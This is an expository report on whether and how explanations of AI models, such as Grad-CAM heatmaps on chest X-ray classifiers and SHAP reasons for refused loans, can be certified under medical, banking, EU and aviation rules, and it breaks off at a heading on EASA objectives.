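# Certifying explanations of AI systems in medicine, transport and finance

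## What it means to certify an explanation

An explanation method is a procedure that takes an AI model, and usually one input to it, and returns a claim about why the model gives its output. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, have built many such methods because most modern models compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or a body it accredits, that a product meets stated requirements for a stated use. Aircraft and many medical devices go through a similar process before they reach the public, while banks mostly answer to supervisors instead. Certifying explanations becomes an issue when a manufacturer, hospital or lender wants to rely on one where a mistake could injure someone or cause them a large loss. People disagree about how good the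 explanation must then be.

### A heatmap and its four uses

A chest X-ray classifier scores a radiograph for several findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and flags each finding whose score is above a threshold. The software can also show the radiograph under a coloured heatmap, or saliency map, which marks the pixels that supposedly drove the score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on images from one US hospital and ran them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the model and the site, so anyone reading the radiographs has good reason to want some sign of which flags to believe.

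One of their classifiers, a network called DenseNet-121, reduces the radiograph to a grid of 10 by 10 cells with 1,024 numbers, or channels, in each cell. To score a finding *c*, it averages every channel over the grid, multiplies each average by a learned weight, and adds up the products and a constant. The heatmap method, Grad-CAM, does the same weighted sum separately in each cell (up to a constant factor):

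M_c(u,v) = Σ_k w_kc · A_k(u,v)

Here A_k(u,v) is the value of channel *k* in the cell at position (u,v), and w_kc is the weight of that channel for the finding. The sum of M_c over all 100 cells is exactly 100 times the difference between the score and its constant. Grad-CAM then sets the negative cells to zero and enlarges the grid to cover the radiograph. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the model flagged pneumonia because of the highlighted pixels, which is how the map is usually read. That claim needs its own evidence, because each cell mixes information from a wide area of the radiograph and the finished map omits whatever counted against the finding.

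The harm a false claim does depends on who uses it. In a research paper, a heatmap supports a claim about a model. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used heatmaps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to argue that COVID-19 classifiers relied partly on laterality markers, the small letters that show which side of the body is which. If the heatmaps had been wrong, other researchers would have lost time until somebody failed to reproduce the result. The three also tested the claim by swapping markers between positive and negative images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

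A developer uses the same heatmap to decide what to repair. The developer may release a flawed model if the map misses a shortcut, or try to fix a problem that does not exist if the map shows a shortcut the model does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) report both kinds of error in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Later testing may catch a missed shortcut, but DeGrave and his co-authors warn that it may not, because some shortcuts work equally well at another hospital.

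A clinician who sees the map has a patient waiting and no later test to rely on. Colour over the correct lung can make a wrong flag look well founded, and colour over a shoulder can lead a radiologist to reject a correct one. In the three-site study, wrong flags usually came with maps as anatomically plausible as those of correct flags. Sarah Jabbour, first author of a clinical trial of such explanations, points out in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that even a true map can do harm if its reader misunderstands it.

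Finally, a manufacturer can give a regulator heatmaps as evidence that the classifier relies on lung tissue and not on markers. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) favours this use and compares it to structural inspection: performance tests measure how well a system did in the past, and an explanation is supposed to clarify why. If the heatmaps are false, the regulator approves the product on a false premise, every hospital that buys it relies on the same premise, and investigators start from the wrong cause after an accident.

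### Families of explanation method

Heatmaps are a form of *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. Grad-CAM works from the network's internal values. LIME, another common method, hides random patches of the image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the changes. SHAP divides the output among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Feature attribution also works for loan applications, where the features include income and debts.

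A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank would have granted a loan if the applicant had owed 2,000 less. Counterfactuals for images require more complex methods. DeGrave and colleagues trained image-generating networks to make COVID-negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks altered the lung fields, as a radiologist would hope, but also the laterality markers and the image borders.

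*Readable models*, such as short rule lists, small decision trees and additive scoring models, need no separate explainer because a person can follow the computation itself. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an explanation "introspective" if it comes from the process that produced the decision, and a post-hoc rationalisation if another procedure infers it from outside. They add that the end user may be unable to tell the two apart. Most attribution and counterfactual methods are post-hoc in the ordinary sense that people apply them after training to models that were not built to be readable.

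*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal components. Researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of components that they claim carry out a particular behaviour. They also train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features, which people then try to name. Sheh and Monteath observe that a printout of every weight and activation would already be an introspective explanation, but a useless one. Mechanistic researchers look for a description that is less detailed than that printout but more detailed than a heatmap.

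### Accurate, faithful, useful

Arguments about explanations often go wrong because people confuse three properties. A model is *accurate* if its outputs match the facts about patients, roads or borrowers. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes, and *useful* if it helps its reader do the job better.

Neither a model's accuracy nor an explanation's faithfulness is evidence of the other. An X-ray classifier may score well at its home hospital by relying on laterality markers, the labels that show left and right. A heatmap that highlights the marker is faithful, even though the model is bad, and is very useful to the developer. A heatmap centred on the lungs would look more plausible to a clinician, but it would misrepresent how the model works.

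Clinical plausibility is not a substitute for faithfulness, although researchers often measure it because they have radiologists' outlines to compare with. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) distinguishes localization, which is overlap with a meaningful region such as a tumour, from faithfulness, which is whether intervening on the regions ranked as important affects the output. A common intervention is to cover part of the image and run the model again. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) does this patch by patch, with 256 runs per case, and also requires the map to overlap the annotated region better than control boxes do. This overlap requirement is stricter than faithfulness as defined here, since a map can correctly show that a model relies on the wrong thing. Covering patches also causes problems, which *Faithful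 Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examines on breast scans.

An explanation's usefulness depends on the reader and the task. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematically faithful explanation may mean nothing to the regulator or engineer who receives it. Sheh and Monteath argue that some uses do not need the true reason at all. A person surprised by a service robot's detour may be better off with a plausible account that is easy to accept, whereas somebody who investigates a crash or checks legal compliance needs the actual reason. A reader's confidence is also a poor proxy for usefulness. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence, which is good only where the trust is deserved. The experiment in *Fool Me Once?*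 (2024) suggests why, since explanations improved people's performance when the explanation's correctness matched the AI's, and harmed it when, for example, a correct AI came with an inaccurate explanation.

### What a journal accepts and what an authority accepts

A finding has research validity when its methods and data support its claim well enough for publication. Certification differs from research validity in nearly every practical way.

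| | Research validity | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A few reviewers whom a journal or conference picks | An authority, or a body it accredits |
| Against what | The norms of the field | Requirements that exist before the product arrives |
| For which use | Whatever data the authors chose | A stated context of use: task, users, inputs, conditions |
| Error rate | An average, set beside earlier methods | A limit that reflects the harm an error can do |
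| Which version | The model as it stood during the experiment | The version in service, with new checks after changes |
| Who answers for failure | The authors, by correction or retraction | The manufacturer, operator or professional, often in law |

Peer reviewers read a manuscript and ask whether the method suits the question, the comparisons are fair, the statistics support the conclusion and the authors admit the weak points. They seldom rerun the code, and when a study uses patient images they often couldn't do so without first getting access to the data. In the three-site X-ray study, Chapagai and colleagues did much of what a careful reviewer looks for, including fixing their hypotheses in advance and labelling every analysis they added later. They also state that they ran no study with readers, so they cannot say how radiologists would use heatmaps at a new hospital. That limitation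 is acceptable in a paper, but a regulator deciding whether the heatmap protects patients mostly needs to know how radiologists would use it.

The same study shows why the context of use has to be so specific. With a threshold tuned at the home hospital, DenseNet-121 caught 42.4% of lung oedema cases there and 0.8% at Stanford, even though it still ranked the Stanford images well. Versions also matter, because small differences in floating-point arithmetic between the computers used for training and for analysis changed 0.18% of the other classifier's decisions, or roughly 550 out of 303,768. This is a minor detail for the study, which analysed one consistent set of outputs, but a certifier would have to ask which set the hospital will get. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study from the US National Academies, reports that most safety standards require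 version control and renewed testing and certification when a system changes.

Image classifiers are far from the error rates expected of safety-critical systems. The National Academies compare 97.0% accuracy, the best result they cite on a standard image-recognition benchmark, with a common expectation of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the first figure describes a component and the second a whole system, and the committee expects engineers to close the gap with backup sensors and fault detection rather than better classifiers alone. Error rates are harder to measure for explanations than for classifiers, because counting wrong explanations requires knowing the right ones. A panel of radiologists can determine what is in the patient's chest, but not what the network computed. On the Stanford benchmark, the peak of the DenseNet-121 heatmap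 fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists placed themselves. The remaining 42.5% is the heatmap's rate of disagreement with radiologists, not its error rate as an explanation. If a network relied on markers in the image, a perfectly faithful heatmap would disagree with the radiologists even more often.

Responsibility is less settled than the table suggests. In medical imaging, the software typically advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies consider this inconsistent with most safety-critical engineering, where the developer should demonstrate compliance before deployment without relying on a human to intervene. Displaying an explanation makes responsibility even less clear, because it encourages practitioners to accept or overrule the software on grounds they cannot check.

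### Tolerable risk and the safety case

None of this amounts to a demand for perfection. The National Academies, adapting an international guide to safety vocabulary, define risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk lies below what society tolerates in that setting. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, which works out at one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying. That is still above zero, and authorities certify the aircraft. By the same reasoning, a certified explanation method could sometimes be wrong, provided that it was wrong rarely enough for the harm at stake and that someone had good evidence of how rarely. (The phrase "certified explanation" also has a narrower technical meaning, an explanation that carries a mathematical proof of some stated property over a stated set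 of inputs.)

In many industries, developers present that evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of use. For the X-ray classifier, the developer might start by claiming that the tool is acceptably safe for use by radiologists reading frontal films of adults at a named group of hospitals. The developer then lists the hazards, including a radiologist trusting a false flag or overlooking a finding that the tool missed. For each hazard, the developer describes a safeguard and gives evidence that it works. Finally, the developer explains why the remaining risk is tolerable, and an assessor can challenge any step of the argument.

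A developer might list the heatmap as a safeguard because radiologists will notice when the classifier relies on the wrong region. Some argue that an explanation relied on for safety must itself be shown to be correct. They reason that a developer must provide evidence that any safeguard works, as with a brake or an alarm, and this one works only if it gives radiologists accurate information about the model.

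The second step is weaker than the first. A heatmap might help only by making a hurried reader look twice, and a trial could detect that benefit without settling whether the map is faithful. It is also unclear whether "shown correct" means a proof covering every permitted input or a measured failure rate on a few hundred films. And medicine already relies on explanations that nobody has verified in this sense. Sheh and Monteath note that much human decision-making is not conscious, so a doctor's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the decision. One reply is that doctors, unlike heatmaps, have years of supervised training, a licence and personal liability. A developer could avoid the requirement by removing the heatmap from the safety case, but radiologists may go on relying on it if it stays on the screen.

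There are three competing views on what should be enough for approval. The first is that any explanation on which safety depends needs a mathematical guarantee. The second is that explanations can serve as graded evidence in a safety case, weighed alongside testing and monitoring and trusted only as far as they have been validated. The third is that approval should not depend on explaining an opaque model, and that regulators should instead rely on tested performance or require a model that people can read.

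## What medical and financial rules ask of an explanation

Few of the rules now in force closely match any of these three views. In medicine and finance, an explanation usually goes to a person, such as a doctor who reviews a recommendation or an applicant who contests a refusal. Regulators have mostly asked whether that person can understand and use the explanation, and have seldom asked for evidence that it is true. The main exception is an American rule about refused loans, which is decades older than SHAP or Grad-CAM. The rules also vary in legal force, from statutes that people can sue under to guidance that a bank may ignore without being reprimanded.

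### Decision support that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work on medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline, and it must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

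The conditions are law. The FDA interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but not binding, and developers may meet the last condition in another way that works. An X-ray classifier can't qualify, however good its heatmap, because it analyses an image. By contrast, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other conditions.

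Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the guidance in full. To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the output should also show the relevant facts and point out missing or corrupted data. The FDA adds that it helps if the doctor can see how the logic applied to that patient, for example how the patient's record matches the criteria in a practice guideline.

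If the software works by matching records to a guideline, that explanation can hardly be false, because the guideline is the computation. A neural network has no such guideline, so its developer would have to show "how the logic applied" with a post-hoc method, and could meet all of these recommendations without comparing the method's results with what the network computes. The FDA does mention one check, usability testing, which some developers may need to find out whether doctors can use the information. The gap matters because, if the explanation satisfies the legal test and the software meets the other conditions, the software does not count as a device, and nobody at the FDA examines the explanation before doctors start to use the software.

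The FDA does recognise one limit, in that it considers that software for urgent decisions fails the test because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. Its reason is automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would therefore fail if the decision were urgent. The cardiovascular program, for example, would remain a device if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency used to attach this limit to another of the conditions, with the same practical effect, and still has not said which decisions count as time-critical.

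### The FDA's draft on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what manufacturers should submit when they seek to market AI software that still counts as a device. The agency issued it as a draft in January 2025, and it was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the FDA's top priorities for the following twelve months, up from the second tier on an earlier list. Even the final version will only make recommendations, although the labelling and quality regulations behind it do bind manufacturers.

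The draft says that if users can switch a heatmap on or off, the manufacturer should describe the option, explain how users configure it, and discuss how it could affect their decisions. It also says the labelling should explain any visualisation that adds context to the output. The manufacturer of the X-ray classifier would therefore tell the FDA what the heatmap is and explain to the radiologist how to read it.

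The FDA defines transparency as clear communication of a device's relevant performance and design to the appropriate people, in a form they can understand and act on. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thinks the draft suggests that the agency wants people besides the end user to understand the device's architecture and logic. A false explanation could meet the FDA's definition if readers found it clear. The FDA also says that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to provide the information, but neither willingness nor trust is a sign that an explanation is correct.

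Risk management does require some evidence. Manufacturers must identify hazards and reduce any unacceptable risk, and they may count a user interface feature as one of the risk controls. If they do, the FDA expects them to analyze how well the control works, separately from describing the interface. A manufacturer who claimed that the heatmap stops radiologists from trusting false flags would need to show that it does. But as with a safety case, the manufacturer would not necessarily have to prove that the heatmap is faithful, and could avoid most of the burden of evidence by presenting the heatmap as optional context.

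National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which is open for comment until 19 October. The discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. One idea in it is a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic. This resembles the view that approval should rest on tested performance.

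### International principles and the NHS standards

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice in medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which regulators coordinate their rules, issued its own version in January 2025. The principles are addressed to developers and have no legal force. Two of the original ten relate to explanations. Developers should consider how well people can interpret the outputs, emphasizing how the human and the AI perform together, and they should give users clear information, including the intended use, training data and known limitations. Neither principle includes a test of whether an explanation matches the model.

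England's National Health Service (NHS) has two binding standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Both require a clinical safety case, monitoring after deployment, and a hazard log that records each hazard with its controls and the supporting evidence. Gigiu (2025) points out in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that the NHS designed these standards for software that always gives the same output for the same input, and that they leave interpretability undefined for AI. A manufacturer can therefore comply without explaining the model.

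Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes to fill the gap by including explanations in existing documents. Developers would put overall feature rankings, such as those from SHAP, in the hazard log to reveal worrying dependencies early. The risk management file would include explanations of individual cases, the clinical evaluation would include evidence that clinicians can interpret the displays, and the safety case would include a summary. After deployment, staff would watch for changes in the explanations over time. Gigiu illustrates the scheme with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. The proposal is conceptual, so it offers no evidence that the extra material would catch a hazard that ordinary testing misses.

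It also has a weakness at the second step, where developers would use SHAP or LIME to confirm that the model's reasoning agrees with clinical expectations, because an explanation can seem plausible without accurately describing the model. The monitoring is ambiguous too, since explanations may drift because the model has started to rely on something else or because the method is unstable. Gigiu calls the resulting audit trail verifiable. An auditor could verify that somebody ran SHAP and filed the output, but the file would be of little use until the developer had established whether the output accurately described the model.

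### Model risk in banks

Banks are responsible for managing "model risk", the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused, and supervisors examine how they do it. Independent validators inside the bank, or outside consultants, check whether a model is conceptually sound and suits its purpose. In banking, explanations are mainly for them and for the managers who approve the model.

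In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, guidance for American banks on managing model risk. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The new guidance is attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026; SR 26-2), and the OCC announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026; Bulletin 2026-13). The agencies still recommend validating a model's conceptual soundness and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. But it contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

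The OCC also rescinded a booklet for its examiners that had explicitly addressed AI and was perhaps American supervisors' most direct statement on explainability. Under the booklet, when a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether its explainability was appropriate for the use. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites the booklet as an example of a supervisor addressing the problem directly.

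The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and fast-changing. It still covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that drafts the refusal letters. The agencies say they plan to ask for public information on banks' use of such systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly but objects that nothing has replaced it. It argues that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges an AI agent, and that the bank will have to come up with its own answer.

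Other supervisors have kept firmer language, although they too ask mostly for understanding.

| Country and document | Standing | What it means for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority, model risk principles (2023) | Supervisory expectations, in effect since May 2024, for banks that use internal models to set capital | Poor explainability counts towards a model's complexity; users should know its merits and limitations |
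| Canada: Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, Guideline E-23 | Final since September 2025, effective May 2027 | In the 2023 draft, validators had to ensure that the relevant people could understand the model |
| United Arab Emirates: central bank, model management standards (2022) | Standards that banks must follow | A bank must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands it |
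| Japan: Financial Services Agency, model risk principles (2021) | Supervisory principles | Validators may rely on the best available information about a third-party model |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because they had bought it from somebody else. The UAE rule, read literally, would make those firms stop using it, while the Japanese principles would let them continue with weaker validation. Neither the UAE nor the Japanese supervisor specifies how a bank would show that its understanding is correct, and a validator who knows a model only through SHAP plots may understand it less well than they think.

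### The Financial Stability Institute's proposal

*Managing explanations* is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. It presents the views of its four authors and is not binding. It deserves a close look because its authors accept that explanation methods are unreliable and try to design supervision that accounts for this.

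They distinguish explainability, which concerns why a model gave an output, from interpretability, which concerns how its inner workings produced it. Neither is a yes-or-no property, so a supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent". They see a role for post-hoc methods partly because people can supposedly keep track of only about seven rules, which puts a sophisticated model out of reach even with complete documentation. But they list five limitations of these methods:

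- **Inaccuracy.** The explanation may not represent the model's actual decision.
- **Instability.** A small change in the input may produce a drastically different explanation.
- **Failure to generalise.** An explanation that holds for one dataset may not hold for a broader population.
- **No ground truth.** There is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
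- **Misleading interpretations.** A false explanation can look plausible, and someone can manipulate a model's explanations on purpose.

The lack of ground truth makes the other four harder to address. A bank can measure instability on its own by slightly changing an applicant's income and rerunning the method. Inaccuracy is harder to measure, for the same reason as with heatmaps.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that under existing guidance, supervisors expect stricter controls on riskier models, and complexity is one of the things that makes a model risky. A deep network used for an important decision will probably get a high risk rating, which brings more demanding requirements for documentation, validation and understanding. As a result, they write, explainability "somewhat ironically" becomes most relevant for the models that lack it. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal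 commentary, goes further and argues that strict application would in effect prohibit the most advanced models.

A bank that can't produce the evidence can use a simpler model, so the problem is not simply a defect in the rules. The paper suggests that supervisors could require inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative explanation techniques. Since a single technique may not be informative enough, banks might need several for different readers.

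What they add is a trade-off. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler challengers across varied scenarios. If it were unambiguously and significantly better, a supervisor could let the bank use it even though it did not fully meet the explainability standard. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards:

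- frequent tests of whether outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them by third parties;
- continuous monitoring, better data governance and human oversight;
- automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions;
- for high-impact uses, readiness to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appears.

Supervisors would be more cautious about models that calculate a bank's required capital. They might allow complex models only for certain types of exposure, or set a stricter floor under the capital figure the model can produce.

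The case for the waiver is that a ban could deprive banks of better risk management and customers of better decisions. This depends on the complex model really being better, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that Canada's supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have questioned whether complexity always brings accuracy. The limit on the shortfall is also hard to apply, because a supervisor can't easily judge whether a model narrowly misses an explainability standard when there is no agreed measure of a correct explanation. CDBF also urges caution about this part of the test.

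Most of the safeguards work even if nobody understands the model. A circuit breaker, for example, limits losses even if every explanation is false. A method can pass a stability test and still give the same wrong reason every time. Together, the safeguards protect a bank's solvency better than they protect an applicant who needs to know why the bank refused them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing model risk guidance contains little about firms' duties to the customers affected.

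### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does address those customers. The Act is directly binding, and its main explanation duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. They also include AI in many medical devices that need outside assessment under EU product law.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a system with no explanation feature.

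Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, override or stop the system, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This last requirement arguably implies a duty of faithfulness, since a false explanation cannot help anyone interpret an output correctly. But the article contains no test for the tools, and much depends on the technical standards that spell out such general duties.

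Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers credit scoring and emergency triage systems, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient whose scan an AI misread could not rely on it.

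An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful.

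EU data protection law already partly requires explanations to be true. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit assessment, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A counterfactual could therefore meet the requirement if it were true of the model that had assessed her.

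### One refused loan

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies whether lenders use a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network. A lender who refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

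The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. This is the clearest requirement for correctness in either sector, but it is narrow, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying whether the problem was eight months or three years.

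The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, applied it to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by pointing to the complexity of its model. It also said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximation. In 2023 it warned lenders against choosing the nearest reason from a sample form when the form doesn't list the true one. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders and applicants can't rely much on such guidance. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, whatever the standing of these two circulars.

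In a made-up example, a lender uses an additive model that gives risk points for four factors and refuses anyone with more than 24. An applicant gets 30. The model is readable, so there is no doubt about how it reached the total. The lender still runs SHAP, which compares the applicant with a reference group and divides the difference in score among the factors. For an additive model, the usual version of SHAP returns, for each factor, exactly the applicant's points minus the group's average.

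| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, narrowly approved | SHAP against all applicants | SHAP against narrowly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 12 | 5 | 10 | +7 | +2 |
| Recent credit applications | 9 | 4 | 4 | +5 | +5 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 3 | 4 | +2 | +1 |
| Length of credit history | 4 | 3 | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 23 | +15 | +7 |

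When the applicant is compared with all applicants, debt is the main reason for the refusal. When they are compared with people who narrowly passed, the main reason is the number of recent credit applications, and the length of their credit history counts in their favour. Both calculations are correct. The commentary to Regulation B allows either comparison as a way to select reasons, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully send the same person notices with different emphasis. The difference is small in a model with four factors, but with several hundred, the choice of reference group can decide which factors appear in the notice at all, because the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

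The notice might give the reasons as "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". It need not include the SHAP values or what would have changed the outcome. In this case, cutting the debt score from 12 points to 6 would have lowered the total to 24 and secured the loan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think such counterfactuals may suit ordinary consumers better than technical explanations. Their example is a mortgage that the lender would have approved if average debt had been 15% lower.

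Now suppose the lender replaces the additive model with an opaque one and SHAP returns the same numbers. To show that debt was a principal reason, the lender would first have to establish that the model made the decision. If a loan officer overruled the score, or a separate policy excluded the applicant, the commentary requires reasons from the part of the process that the applicant failed, and a SHAP analysis of the model would not supply them. The lender would also need to have kept the exact model version and input data, because the reasons may differ for a retrained model.

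The lender could then lower the applicant's debt in the model's input, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the score hardly changes, the result casts doubt on the stated reason. If the score falls, the result supports the claim that debt mattered, but not necessarily the number SHAP assigned to it. For example, a model might add 12 points only when debt and recent applications are both high. With applicants who have neither problem as the baseline, SHAP would assign 6 points to each factor, but fixing either one would remove all 12.

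Such reruns can mislead if the lender lowers the debt in the file but leaves the monthly repayments unchanged. This creates an applicant who could not exist, and the model's response may reveal little about real people. The lender should change related inputs together, and check whether the main reasons stay the same when it uses a different reference group or repeats any random sampling that SHAP uses. It could also run its whole notice-writing process on models whose reasons it already knows, such as the additive one above, and count how often the correct factors reach the notice. A high failure rate would be strong evidence against the process, but a low one would be only indirect evidence that it works on the opaque model.

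The applicant can't run any of these tests because they have only the notice, not the model. Unless the lender runs them voluntarily, a false reason is likely to be discovered only when an examiner or a court gets access to the model and someone runs the tests.

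## What aviation and road-vehicle standards ask of an explanation

Explanations of AI in transport serve mostly as engineering evidence, alongside tests and design records. An aircraft engineer, for example, needs to know that a component does what its specification says and nothing else. Pilots and air traffic controllers sometimes need explanations too. The documents that cover explanations in transport are newer than the rules on explaining credit refusals and have less legal force. Most are guidance, drafts or voluntary standards.

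### From a requirement to a line of code

Aviation authorities approve conventional software largely on evidence of how its developers built and checked it. For example, software might be required to sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes a condition that checks the altitude and the gear. A tester works from the same requirement and tries 490 feet with the gear up, 490 feet with it down, and 510 feet with it up. The developer records the links between requirement, code and tests so that an assessor can check that every requirement was implemented and tested, and that every piece of code has a requirement behind it. The second check guards against functions that nobody asked for.

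The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Developers who follow it measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. If no test runs a line of code, either a test is missing or the line shouldn't be there.

Suppose the software is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace), describes how this breaks the trace from requirements to code. The network's behaviour comes from its training images rather than from "shall" statements. Its implementation consists of learned weights, and nobody can identify which ones carry out a given requirement. Every neuron takes part to some degree in processing every image, so a single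 test can reach 100% coverage, and the measure is no longer informative. Developers also train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one on board, which can change its behaviour slightly, as a change of computer did in the three-site X-ray study.

An explanation could in principle restore part of the trace. If researchers showed that a particular circuit detects the runway edges, an assessor might treat that circuit somewhat like a section of code. Tracing in the other direction, to rule out unwanted functions, is much harder because the developer would need an account of everything the network does, and most explanation methods describe only one output or one behaviour. For example, correct heatmaps from clear days would not reveal a response that appears only in fog.

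The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved traceability from the code to the learning process. It calls this "learning assurance" in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024. Developers should show, with adequate confidence, that they found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, the records should let an auditor follow each version of a model back through its training runs to the raw data. The auditor can then establish how a weight was produced, but not what it does in the model. EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability because it considers explaining a model impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance. Under this approach, an explanation can add to the evidence from data and testing but can't replace it.

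### EASA's objectives for engineers and investigators

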